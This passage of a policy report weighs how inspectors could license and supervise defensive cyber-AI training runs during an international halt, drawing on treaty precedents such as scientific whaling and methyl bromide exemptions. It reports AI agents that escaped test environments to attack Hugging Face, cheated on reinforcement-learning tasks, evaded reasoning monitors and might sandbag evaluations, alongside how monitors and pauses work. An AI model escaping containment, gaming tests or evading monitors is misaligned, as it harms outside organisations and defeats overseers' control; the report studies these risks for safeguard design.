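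In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted nearly the same definition in its policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Under the policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith research. Someone who looks for flaws in devices in order to extort money from their owners, for example, is not acting in good faith, even if they call the work research.

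These tests mostly use what a person did, where he did it and what happened to the results as evidence of his motive. A licensing body could also consider two facts that courts weigh under the Copyright Act's separate exemption for encryption research: whether the researcher has suitable training or experience, and whether he told the copyright owner what he had found.

Another approach is to check only whether the person had permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database, however bad his reason. Permission is much easier to prove than motive, but a rule based on permission alone would not cover a trusted employee who misuses a cyber model on software he is allowed to examine.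 OpenAI's policy covers this case too, because it treats malicious intent as abuse even when the user has authorisation.

The legal tests have one serious limitation as a guide to licensing. A court applies them after the research has happened, with the records in front of it, and the researcher needed nobody's approval to begin. The licensing body has to decide before the model exists. It could consider the same kinds of facts about an applicant's earlier projects, then apply the tests in full when a licensee asks to renew. This favours established applicants, which is unfair to a good newcomer but hard to avoid when a mistake may be irreversible.

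### What an applicant can prove

| Question | Evidence the applicant can supply | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the applicant? | Business registration, ownership records, identity checks on named staff | Whether someone undeclared directs it |
| Does it do security work? | Credits for published flaws, accreditation, references that the body checks with clients | Why it wants a stronger model |
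| May it examine this software? | Written permission from the owner, or proof that it maintains the code | Whether staff will stay within that permission |
| Who will have access? | A capped list of names, background checks, sign-in records | Whether one of them will sell or leak the model |
| Who will repair the flaws? | Agreements with maintainers, a record of past reports and accepted patches | Whether it will report every flaw |
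| Whom does it serve? | Client list, sources of money, any military or intelligence contracts | What its government may demand later |
| Can it control its models? | A full history of incidents, an outsider's test of its containment | How a model that doesn't exist yet will behave |

The licensing body should obtain as much of this information as possible from someone other than the applicant. A public register of vulnerability credits is better than a list on the applicant's website, and an inspection of the applicant's computers is better than a signed attestation. The body should refuse an applicant that hides an incident or a client, because this is one of the few signs of bad faith that the body can find in documents.

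Documents cannot prove an applicant's intentions, or that a government will not interfere with a licensee. Events in 2026 give little reassurance about interference, since Anthropic had to withdraw two models within days of releasing one of them to the public. Documents also cannot prove that a licensee reports every flaw it finds. A company could send maintainers 900 flaws, keep the ten most valuable, and still appear to have an excellent disclosure record. Only someone who can compare the model's logs with the reports that maintainers received would notice the omission.

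## Supervising the licensed training run

Inspectors can check much of what a licensee does while the model trains, although documents cannot show that it will keep its promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how rival states might do this. It is a working paper for RAND, an American policy research institute, and draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors have to confirm both that a developer's declared work is accurately reported and within the rules, and that the developer does no other large-scale work. The scheme is only about as good as its weakest check, because a developer that wanted to cheat would exploit that one.

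Baker and colleagues consider much larger projects than a defensive cyber model, using thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even a thousand H100 chips, running for two months at the half speed assumed in the draft treaty, would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A licensed run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would take the same chips six days. At that size, methods based on sampling and estimation could easily miss a violation. But because the licensee has asked for permission, inspectors can demand far closer access than a state would grant to all its data centres.

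### Before the run: declaration and approval

The draft treaty already requires a declaration of code, data and planned FLOP, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors. A licence should also require a declaration of the starting model and the chips. Inspectors could start reviewing code and data immediately because this requires no new technology, but they might not do it well.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how hard it is to supervise a training run, even for the people who wrote the code. Reinforcement learning uses environments, each made up of a task and the software that scores it. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and its checks flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults including broken tasks and scoring that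 a model could cheat. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Foreign inspectors, who know the code less well, would probably miss more. A licensee could make their work easier by using one scoring method throughout a defensive run, such as checking that a patch stops a crash and the program still works. Inspectors could then study that method once and spend the rest of their time on the individual tasks. A licensee that wanted a thousand different environments would probably have to wait longer for inspectors to review them.

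Secrecy is the harder problem, because the training data may include unpatched flaws. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to let a rival check data without keeping it. One is Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets several parties submit encrypted data to a program they have all read in advance. The chip then signs the result to prove that this program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break current versions. The other is a small group of computers that both sides physically guard, which can take in large amounts of information but output only a short verdict.

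A short verdict would also give the Technical Body less to pass on to the two governments, but even that can reveal too much about software flaws. Twenty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one line in a program of ten million lines, since 2^24 is about 16.8 million. Both sides would have to read the checking program as closely as the data and keep the number of answers very small. Nobody has built such a facility for a treaty, though its parts are fairly ordinary.

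### Why the run is dangerous in itself

Inspectors also have to protect outsiders from the model while it trains. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when its AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over six days, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. These counts come from METR, an institute that tests AI models, and appear in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

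OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, during a training run two months before the attack. Attempts to cheat became more common during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests. A licensed run could go wrong in the same way long before anyone tests the finished model.

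Tasks that the agents could not solve made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because most already had the answers that counted and the break-in did not raise their scores. Unsolvable tasks are a particular worry in defensive training, because someone who trains a model to find unknown flaws can't know in advance whether a given program contains one. The training may therefore include many impossible tasks unless it uses confirmed flaws.

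Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that an outside firm had set up wrongly. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. Some affected real people and organisations, though the institute knew of no real harm. An inspector who tests a licensed model can therefore cause an incident as easily as the licensee can.

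The newest evidence, on GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the July attack, with decoy targets that an honest agent should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

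The two results can both be right because the tests differ. OpenAI had learned from July what to look for, and its model behaved well in a test based on that case but worse in one that someone else had designed. OpenAI seems to accept the general point, since on 9 September it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A licensing body should therefore design some tests itself and not show them to the licensee.

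### During the run: checking what the chips do

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Some layers are much closer to ready than others.

| Layer | What it could show about a licensed run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data the chips used | Early versions exist, probably breakable |
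| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the activity | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Secret tasks or copies | Available now |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Available now |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and hidden customers | Available now, but hard for others to check |

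Baker and colleagues think determined states could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For the first licences, inspectors would have to be on site with the machines, as Scher and colleagues also expect for the early years of their treaty.

Inspectors on site could repeat parts of the training. The licensee would save the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of everything used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. A match shows that the declared code and data produce the later saved weights from the earlier ones.

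Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the licensee secretly trains its model on exploits in ten of them. If inspectors repeat 100 intervals, the chance that they pick at least one of the ten is about 65 per cent. Repeating 300 raises the chance to about 97 per cent, but uses 30 per cent more compute than the run alone. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A ban on any exploit training has to cover all the data, because a short burst may be enough to teach the skill.

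Checking a training run by repeating it has two technical problems. A dishonest licensee might construct data that produces the right weights by a forbidden route, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open research question. Reinforcement learning is also hard to repeat exactly because the model's attempts at a task vary. Saving every attempt would help, but it would create a large archive of working attacks.

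Inspectors also need to look for work that the licensee did not declare. They could estimate the chips' total computation from power readings and subtract the declared work. But a 5 per cent error on a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could hide 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, two and a half times what the draft treaty lets anyone do without supervision. The main risk is that a hidden run could start from the licensed weights, which nobody else has. The extra compute matters less, since a cheating licensee could do almost as much legally elsewhere.

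Whistleblowers and interviews work now, but they depend on enough people knowing about a violation. Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods are reliable for small projects, which need few accomplices. This conflicts with the advice to keep the staff small so that fewer people can leak the model. One way around the conflict would be to place a resident inspector from each side in the team, since the licensee could not count on the inspectors' silence.

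There is a small precedent for letting outside investigators into an AI company. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study the July attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI redacted the report, though the investigators wrote that, apart from exceptions they marked, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders can therefore read a leading company's records on its premises, but a treaty inspector should be able to choose the dates without the company's permission.

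### Who can stop it

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Testing paused after an outage in early July and resumed once OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system. OpenAI did not detect the intrusion into its own network until 19 July, eight days after agents had got into Hugging Face's production systems.

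In June, the people deciding whether to continue had no clear instruction to stop, so more alerts alone would not have helped. OpenAI later made pausing the default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

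A licence could adopt the 30-minute rule almost unchanged, but also let inspectors stop the run and require their consent to restart it. The licensee's staff want the run to finish, and a default pause counters that bias well. An inspector from a rival state may want the run to fail, so the licence could let an inspector stop it without proof for only a day or two, after which a neutral panel would decide whether it restarts. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, then closer investigation, a temporary pause and finally partial penalties.

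People also need to check the monitors, many of which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests that told them to try. Inspectors should therefore watch what leaves the computers as well as what the model writes. Anthropic has built a filter that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A licence could require such a filter from the start.

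Stopping a training run need not waste all of it. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. It discarded three days of training, went back to weights saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments. A licence could specify the same remedy for a failed test, which would give inspectors an option between ignoring the problem and ending the project.

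The licensee should also test intermediate versions of the model, perhaps after every tenth of the planned compute. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten tests is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. After a first failure, the licensee should therefore pause the run and test again on fresh tasks, returning to an earlier version only if the model fails again.

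### Testing for spillover

Spillover is any gain in general or offensive ability from training meant for defence. To measure it, inspectors would test the model before and after the run and compare the difference with a limit everyone had agreed on beforehand. They would need three sets of tests. General tests cover ordinary programming and reasoning. AI-research tests cover building better models, such as by speeding up a training program, which a halt most needs to prevent. Offensive tests cover the stages of an attack.

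The limits should differ by capability. A model that practises patching will probably become a better programmer, so allowing no gain in general ability would forbid every useful run. The limit on gains in AI research ability should be close to zero. For offensive skills, the limit should apply to the later stages of an attack, such as building a reliable exploit or moving through a network, because defenders need the skills used in the earlier stages.

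A limit on gains alone would also be unfair. A team that starts from an old public model could gain 20 points and still have a weaker model than others already run. A team that starts from the world's strongest model might gain two points and produce a model stronger than any before it, which is worse. Inspectors should also cap capability at the level of the best model that existed when the halt began, and apply the cap strictly to AI research.

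Suppose that a model solves 40 per cent of the AI-research tasks before the run and 44 per cent after it, and the limit is a gain of 6 points. For a test with n separate tasks each time, the uncertainty in the gain is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n]

where b and a are the shares solved before and after. With 200 tasks the margin is about 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 14. With 5,000 tasks the margin falls to about 2 points, and the gain is probably under the limit. Using the same tasks both times would reduce the noise, but few tests of advanced skills have thousands of tasks.

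Because of this noise, the drafter has to decide whether inspectors or the licensee should have the burden of proof. If inspectors must prove that the gain exceeded the limit, a small, poor test helps the licensee. It is clearly better to require the licensee to show that even the top of the uncertainty range lies under the limit, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. UK AISI has published a free tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops it once they are precise enough. A licence could use it, provided the test stops when the result is precise and not as soon as it is favourable.

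A saturated test cannot measure further improvement. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests exploits in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, so no successor can score higher. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that version, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. But with 20 tasks, the formula above gives a margin of about 30 points, and tests recent enough to trust will often be too small to measure a modest gain.

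Tests that are too hard can also hide progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside comparison of Astra with another model, done by a security company on real software with no planted flaws. Astra did much better on the easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any in the top tier. A licence that relied only on the top tier would have shown no change.

Cheating distorts the scores further. In July UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of the tasks honestly and another 10 per cent by cheating, and after training it solves 55 per cent honestly and no longer cheats. Its score falls from 60 to 55 although its skill has improved. An inspector who reads only the scores would approve the run. Someone has to read a good sample of the transcripts so that the comparison counts only honest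 solutions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card has a section on what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded. A model that worked out that a high score would end its training might deliberately underperform, and inspectors would then underestimate spillover. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what later occurred, and has since added tests for that behaviour.

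A stricter test would avoid part of this problem. Inspectors could train copies of the starting model and the finished model on exploits, using the same small number of FLOP for each, and compare the results. This would measure how much the licensed run had helped someone who later stole the model, and a model would find it harder to hide a skill that the extra training rewards. Inspectors would have to destroy the two attack models the test creates. No inspection body has run this test for a licence, and someone should try it on an old model first.

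### The company pauses of 2026

Some of these conditions have already been tried. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work and decided, one activity at a time, what could continue. Each decision resembled a small exemption from a self-imposed halt.

| What stopped | What continued or resumed early | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: running frontier models in research clusters with access to code execution or the internet | A limited, more secure way to run code | Review of each activity |
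| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Security, safety and alignment work | Hardened environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: outsiders' cyber tests of unreleased models | Its own tests, after a brief pause | A set of practices for every tester |
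| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | A real-time filter, and manual review in some cases |

Neither company relaxed its safeguards for defensive cyber work. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra and to every activity involving cyber models or cyber tasks. It moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, but held that work to the same standard. This is a sensible pattern for a licence, under which an applicant with a good purpose would be reviewed earlier but would have to meet the same conditions.

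Restarting training in stages is also worth copying. OpenAI ran smaller training runs to test its safeguards before it restarted the largest one on 28 August, and even then it held back some smaller experiments. Anthropic let most reinforcement learning resume but held back some environments until a person had reviewed them and others until it had a better filter. It also required the outside firms that test its unreleased models to use sealed environments, to confirm before starting that every task has a solution, and to monitor the tests as they run. The licensing body's own testers should meet the same requirements, given what happened at the UK AI Security Institute.

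OpenAI based the scope of its August pause on whether it planned to release a model. It never intended to release the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack, and had to quarantine the weights separately. A halt that exempted models for internal use would not have covered that model.

These pauses were weak because each company judged itself. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them. On 18 August it said that its largest run was still on hold, and on 28 August it restarted the run. The decision may well have been right, but no outsider could have blocked it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is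 slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes the lack of a referee, and recalls that in February Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, arguing that rivals would race ahead. An international halt would remove much of that excuse, but a licensee whose rival also had a licence could still use it.

### After the run: custody, use and deletion

Once training ends, the weights are the most dangerous thing the licensee has. Inspectors can count chips, which are big and expensive, but a person could carry a set of weights out on a drive. Custody of the weights therefore has to start before the first training step. It also has to cover every saved version, because the checks described above depend on saving many of them.

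Ordinary security measures could begin at once. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Limiting the amount of outgoing data works particularly well for weights because they take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the computers could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy it over the network. That limit would still allow hundreds of millions of words of bug reports and patches a day, more than any maintainer could read. The limit would not stop an employee from removing a disk, so guards and cameras would still be necessary.

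The two governments could also share custody of the weights. The licensee would encrypt them, and each government would hold half of the key, so the model could start only if both agreed. Splitting a key is an old technique, but the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the machine might read them there. Baker and colleagues suggest that better security features could restrict decryption to approved chips and make every use of the model visible, but these features still need to be developed. Until then, the weights would have to stay in one guarded building, and approved defenders would send their code there.

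Keeping the model in one place makes limits on its use enforceable, because inspectors can then access the records of that use. A program could match each confirmed flaw in the records against the reports that maintainers received. The records would list unpatched flaws, so they need the same protection as the weights. OpenAI already monitors every use of Astra with tools inside the company, which suggests that closely monitoring a single licensed model is feasible, although expensive.

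Deletion is the weakest step, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. Shared encryption helps if the licensee encrypted every version of the weights as it was saved. The two governments could then destroy their halves of the key, making every encrypted copy useless, including stolen ones. Only unencrypted copies would remain usable, so inspectors would have to look for them during training, while the weights are in use on the chips.

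## What happened to exemptions in earlier treaties

No inspector has yet supervised a licensed training run under a halt, but states have often banned an activity and then allowed some of it for a good purpose. Four such exemptions have a long enough record to be worth studying: whaling for science, a pesticide for farmers who had no substitute, research on banned weapons for protection against them, and nuclear explosions for civil engineering. They were chosen because they are well documented and resemble a defensive cyber licence in some way, so they show what can happen to an exemption but not how often it happens.

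### Scientific whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. This moratorium left in place an exemption in the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which set up the Commission. Article VIII lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The Commission's Scientific Committee can comment on a planned permit but cannot refuse it, and the whalers may sell the meat.

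The government that wanted the whales therefore also issued the permits to catch them. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic, the following season. It gave the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation established in 1987. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* is the official record of catches, and it includes whales that crews killed but failed to land.

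| Japanese programme | Seasons | Planned catch each year | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA, Antarctic | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | About 300 minke whales, later 400 | 6,816 |
| JARPA II, Antarctic | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | About 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales | 3,911 |
| NEWREP-A, Antarctic | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 minke whales | 1,337 |
| North Pacific and coastal programmes | 1994 to 2019 | Varied | 5,573 |

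The total is 17,637 whales. Iceland, Norway and South Korea also used the exemption but killed only 920 whales between them, so Japan killed about 95 per cent of the whales taken under it. Japan's annual catch under permit rose from 273 in 1987 to 540 in 1995 and 1,243 in 2005, counting each Antarctic season under the year it began.

These numbers are large for a research programme but small beside the whaling the moratorium stopped. Japan and the Soviet Union together killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic in each of the last two seasons before Japan began its research programme. In 1987/88 Japan killed 273 there and the Soviet Union killed none. Even in its biggest season, the exempted Antarctic hunt was about a sixth the size of the earlier commercial one, so the exemption weakened the ban considerably but did not cancel it.

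### The Court's test of purpose

Australia sued Japan in 2010 at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, and New Zealand intervened on Australia's side. Australia argued that JARPA II was commercial whaling under another name. *Whaling in the Antarctic* records some of Australia's evidence, including a Japanese official's remark in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context.

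According to the International Court of Justice's official summary of *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research at all, and then whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. This test did not require them to decide who was right about the motive. They found that the programme did involve research, but that the killing was not for purposes of it.

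The judges declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The judges thought these described one expert's idea of good science, not the meaning of the treaty. They accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research.

To decide what the killing was for, they asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not judge whether the objectives were important or whether Japan had found the best way of pursuing them. They looked at evidence such as:

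- how Japan had decided to use lethal methods
- how many whales it planned to kill, and how it chose the number
- whether the actual catch matched the plan
- how long the programme would last
- what scientific results it had produced
- whether it worked with related research projects

The judges observed that governments often pursue several goals at once, so a reasonable programme was not unlawful just because an official also wanted to keep a whaling fleet in work. But that wish could not justify killing any more whales than the research needed. Japan could likewise sell the meat to fund research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise the money. The judges also expected Japan, as the state that had issued the permits, to explain the objective basis for its decision.

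Japan's explanation for JARPA II was weak. It had doubled the planned catch of minke whales and added two species, although the programme's objectives largely overlapped with those of JARPA. It also launched JARPA II about a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. The judges accepted that some data required dead whales, but found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods, such as biopsies and satellite tags, could replace part of the catch.

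The actual catch also counted against Japan. In seven seasons its crews killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, though the plan called for 50 of each every year. They killed only 103 minke whales in 2012/13. Japan kept the same targets but said it could still get meaningful results from far fewer whales, which undermined its case for the larger number. The programme had no end date, and after killing some 3,600 minke whales Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's objectives.

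The Court ordered Japan, by twelve votes to four, to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met the procedural requirements by submitting its research plan in advance with the required information, so meeting those requirements is evidently not enough to make a permit lawful.

Judges could apply most of this test to a licensed training run without deciding whether the company sincerely wanted to protect hospitals. They could ask why it needed 5 × 10^23 FLOP when it had tried only 10^23, whether it had seriously tested existing models, and how many of the promised patches maintainers had accepted. A licensee that promised to repair a thousand flaws, repaired fifty, and then applied to renew the licence at the same size would be in much the same position as Japan in 2014.

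### What Japan did after the judgment

The judgment came only after the two programmes had killed 10,727 whales in the Antarctic, 794 of them in the seasons after Australia filed its case. The judgment was also narrow. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, notes that it did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out later whaling that met the convention's requirements.

Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then designed a successor, NEWREP-A, with a smaller target of 333 whales a season. It caught 335, 335, 333 and 334 over four seasons, which corrected one fault the judges had found, the gap between planned and actual catches. The need for killing was still in doubt. Legal Planet's *Japan removes whaling from ICJ jurisdiction* (2015) quotes a review's conclusion that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling". The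 Scientific Committee could not confirm the need either, according to a joint protest by several governments published on the Irish government's news site, MerrionStreet.ie.

On 6 October 2015, weeks before the new programme's first hunt, the Government of Japan (2015) withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about researching, conserving or using living resources of the sea. This meant that nobody could bring the new programme before the Court, and such disputes would go instead to the procedures under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The ruling against the earlier programme did not reduce use of the exemption for long. By 2018 Japan's catch under permit in both oceans had reached 640 whales, more than in any year since 2009.

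Japan's grievance deserves some weight. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) pointed out that the Commission was legally obliged to reconsider the moratorium by 1990 and had never properly done so, and that the convention was also meant to provide for an orderly whaling industry. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. It now sets its own catch limits, which its Fisheries Agency lists by year in *Whaling Affairs*.

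From 2020 to 2022 Japan's commercial whalers killed between 270 and 307 whales a year, less than half the number that its researchers had killed in 2018. The comparison is imperfect because the commercial fleet no longer went to the Antarctic, but the research exemption probably sustained a larger hunt than ordinary demand would have. The dispute over the moratorium is also relevant to an AI halt, because developers who see no credible way for the halt to end will have a strong reason to treat the exemption as a substitute for the training they have lost.

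### Methyl bromide and the yearly test of need

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pumped into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. It also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

The parties had defined the term in 1997. A use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, the parties should allow new production only if three further conditions hold:

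- users have taken all feasible steps to reduce the amount they need and the amount that escapes
- existing stocks cannot supply the gas
- the country is making a real effort to develop substitutes and get them approved

The UN Environment Programme's page *Methyl bromide* explains that a government must report its stocks of the chemical when it nominates a critical use. This condition is the closest treaty precedent for asking a cyber applicant why existing models are not enough.

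A farmers' group applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. An international committee of experts then examines the nomination and recommends a tonnage, which may be lower than the request. Finally, all the parties to the Protocol approve a quantity for a named country, crop and year, by vote or, more often, by consensus. If the country wants more gas for the following year, it has to make its case again, although some approvals have come two years ahead.

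The Montreal Protocol's critical-use exemption for methyl bromide began badly. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that in March 2004 industrialised countries obtained exemptions for over 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and for over 2,600 tonnes more at a later meeting. For 2006 they obtained over 11,700 tonnes, plus another 3,000 provisionally. They argued that no economically viable substitute existed. The word "economically" made this easier to argue, because almost any substitute costs something. Anyone drafting a need test for cyber models should expect a similar argument, that running an old model for longer is possible but too expensive.

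The United States was by far the largest user. The figures below compare the amounts the parties approved for it with the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes given in *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived US government page.

| Year | Tonnes approved for the United States | Share of the 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
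| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

The United States then stopped requesting exemptions. Other countries kept requesting them, but for far smaller amounts. UNEP lists a decision on critical uses for every year up to 2025, two decades after production officially ended. In the decision for 2025, the parties noted "significant reductions in critical-use nominations".

In its first year, the methyl bromide exemption looked much worse than the whaling one. It left the United States with more than a third of its old consumption, whereas Japan took about a seventh of its previous Antarctic catch in its first research season. After that, the American allowance fell almost to nothing while Japan's catch more than quadrupled, so the first-year figures were a poor guide to which exemption to worry about.

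The yearly procedure probably caused much of the decline. Applicants had to defend their tonnage against new evidence each time, and every farmer who switched successfully made it harder for the others to claim that switching was impossible. Better substitutes also contributed, and they reached the market partly because the phase-out had created demand for them.

A second exemption lets countries use methyl bromide to kill pests in goods and their packing at the border, a treatment known as quarantine and pre-shipment. UNEP notes that these uses are exempt from the phase-out schedule, though countries must report them. The treaty sets no limit on the amount, and governments do not have to show need each year. Worldwide use for this purpose has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, many times what the parties now approve for critical uses.

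The two exemptions covered the same chemical under the same treaty, but only the one that required yearly approval shrank. The approval requirement may not be the only reason, since quarantine officers may have fewer substitutes than farmers, and importing countries often insist on the treatment. A halt that exempted "defensive cybersecurity" as a category and required developers only to report their runs would resemble the quarantine exemption.

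In an emergency, the Montreal Protocol also lets a country notify the secretariat and use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide without waiting for approval. Experts check afterwards whether the use met the criteria for a critical use. This works because the amount is small and the gas is soon gone. A government facing a wave of cyber attacks might likewise ask to train a model first and justify the run later, but the model would still exist if the experts rejected the justification.

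### Protective research on banned weapons

Soldiers and doctors cannot test gas masks, detectors or antidotes properly without some of the poison. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons therefore both allow work on the banned substances for protection, but they handle it very differently. These exemptions are the closest parallel to one for defensive cyber models, because protective work and weapons work start with the same material.

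#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds it in "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. A test of intention alone would have been almost impossible to enforce. The negotiators added precise limits for the most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin and VX:

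- A state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, for all permitted purposes, and may acquire at most one tonne a year.
- It may make them for protection at one small declared facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres.
- It may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protection at one other approved facility.
- It may transfer them only to another member state, which may not pass them on, and both states must give notice beforehand.

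Each state declares every year what these facilities made and used, and what it plans for the following year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the facilities to check the declarations against the records, equipment and stock.

The one-tonne limit is the main safeguard. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia declared about 40,000. One tonne is enough for testing masks but far too little for a war on that scale. Inspectors therefore do not have to find out what the staff intend, because a state that respected the limit would not have an arsenal.

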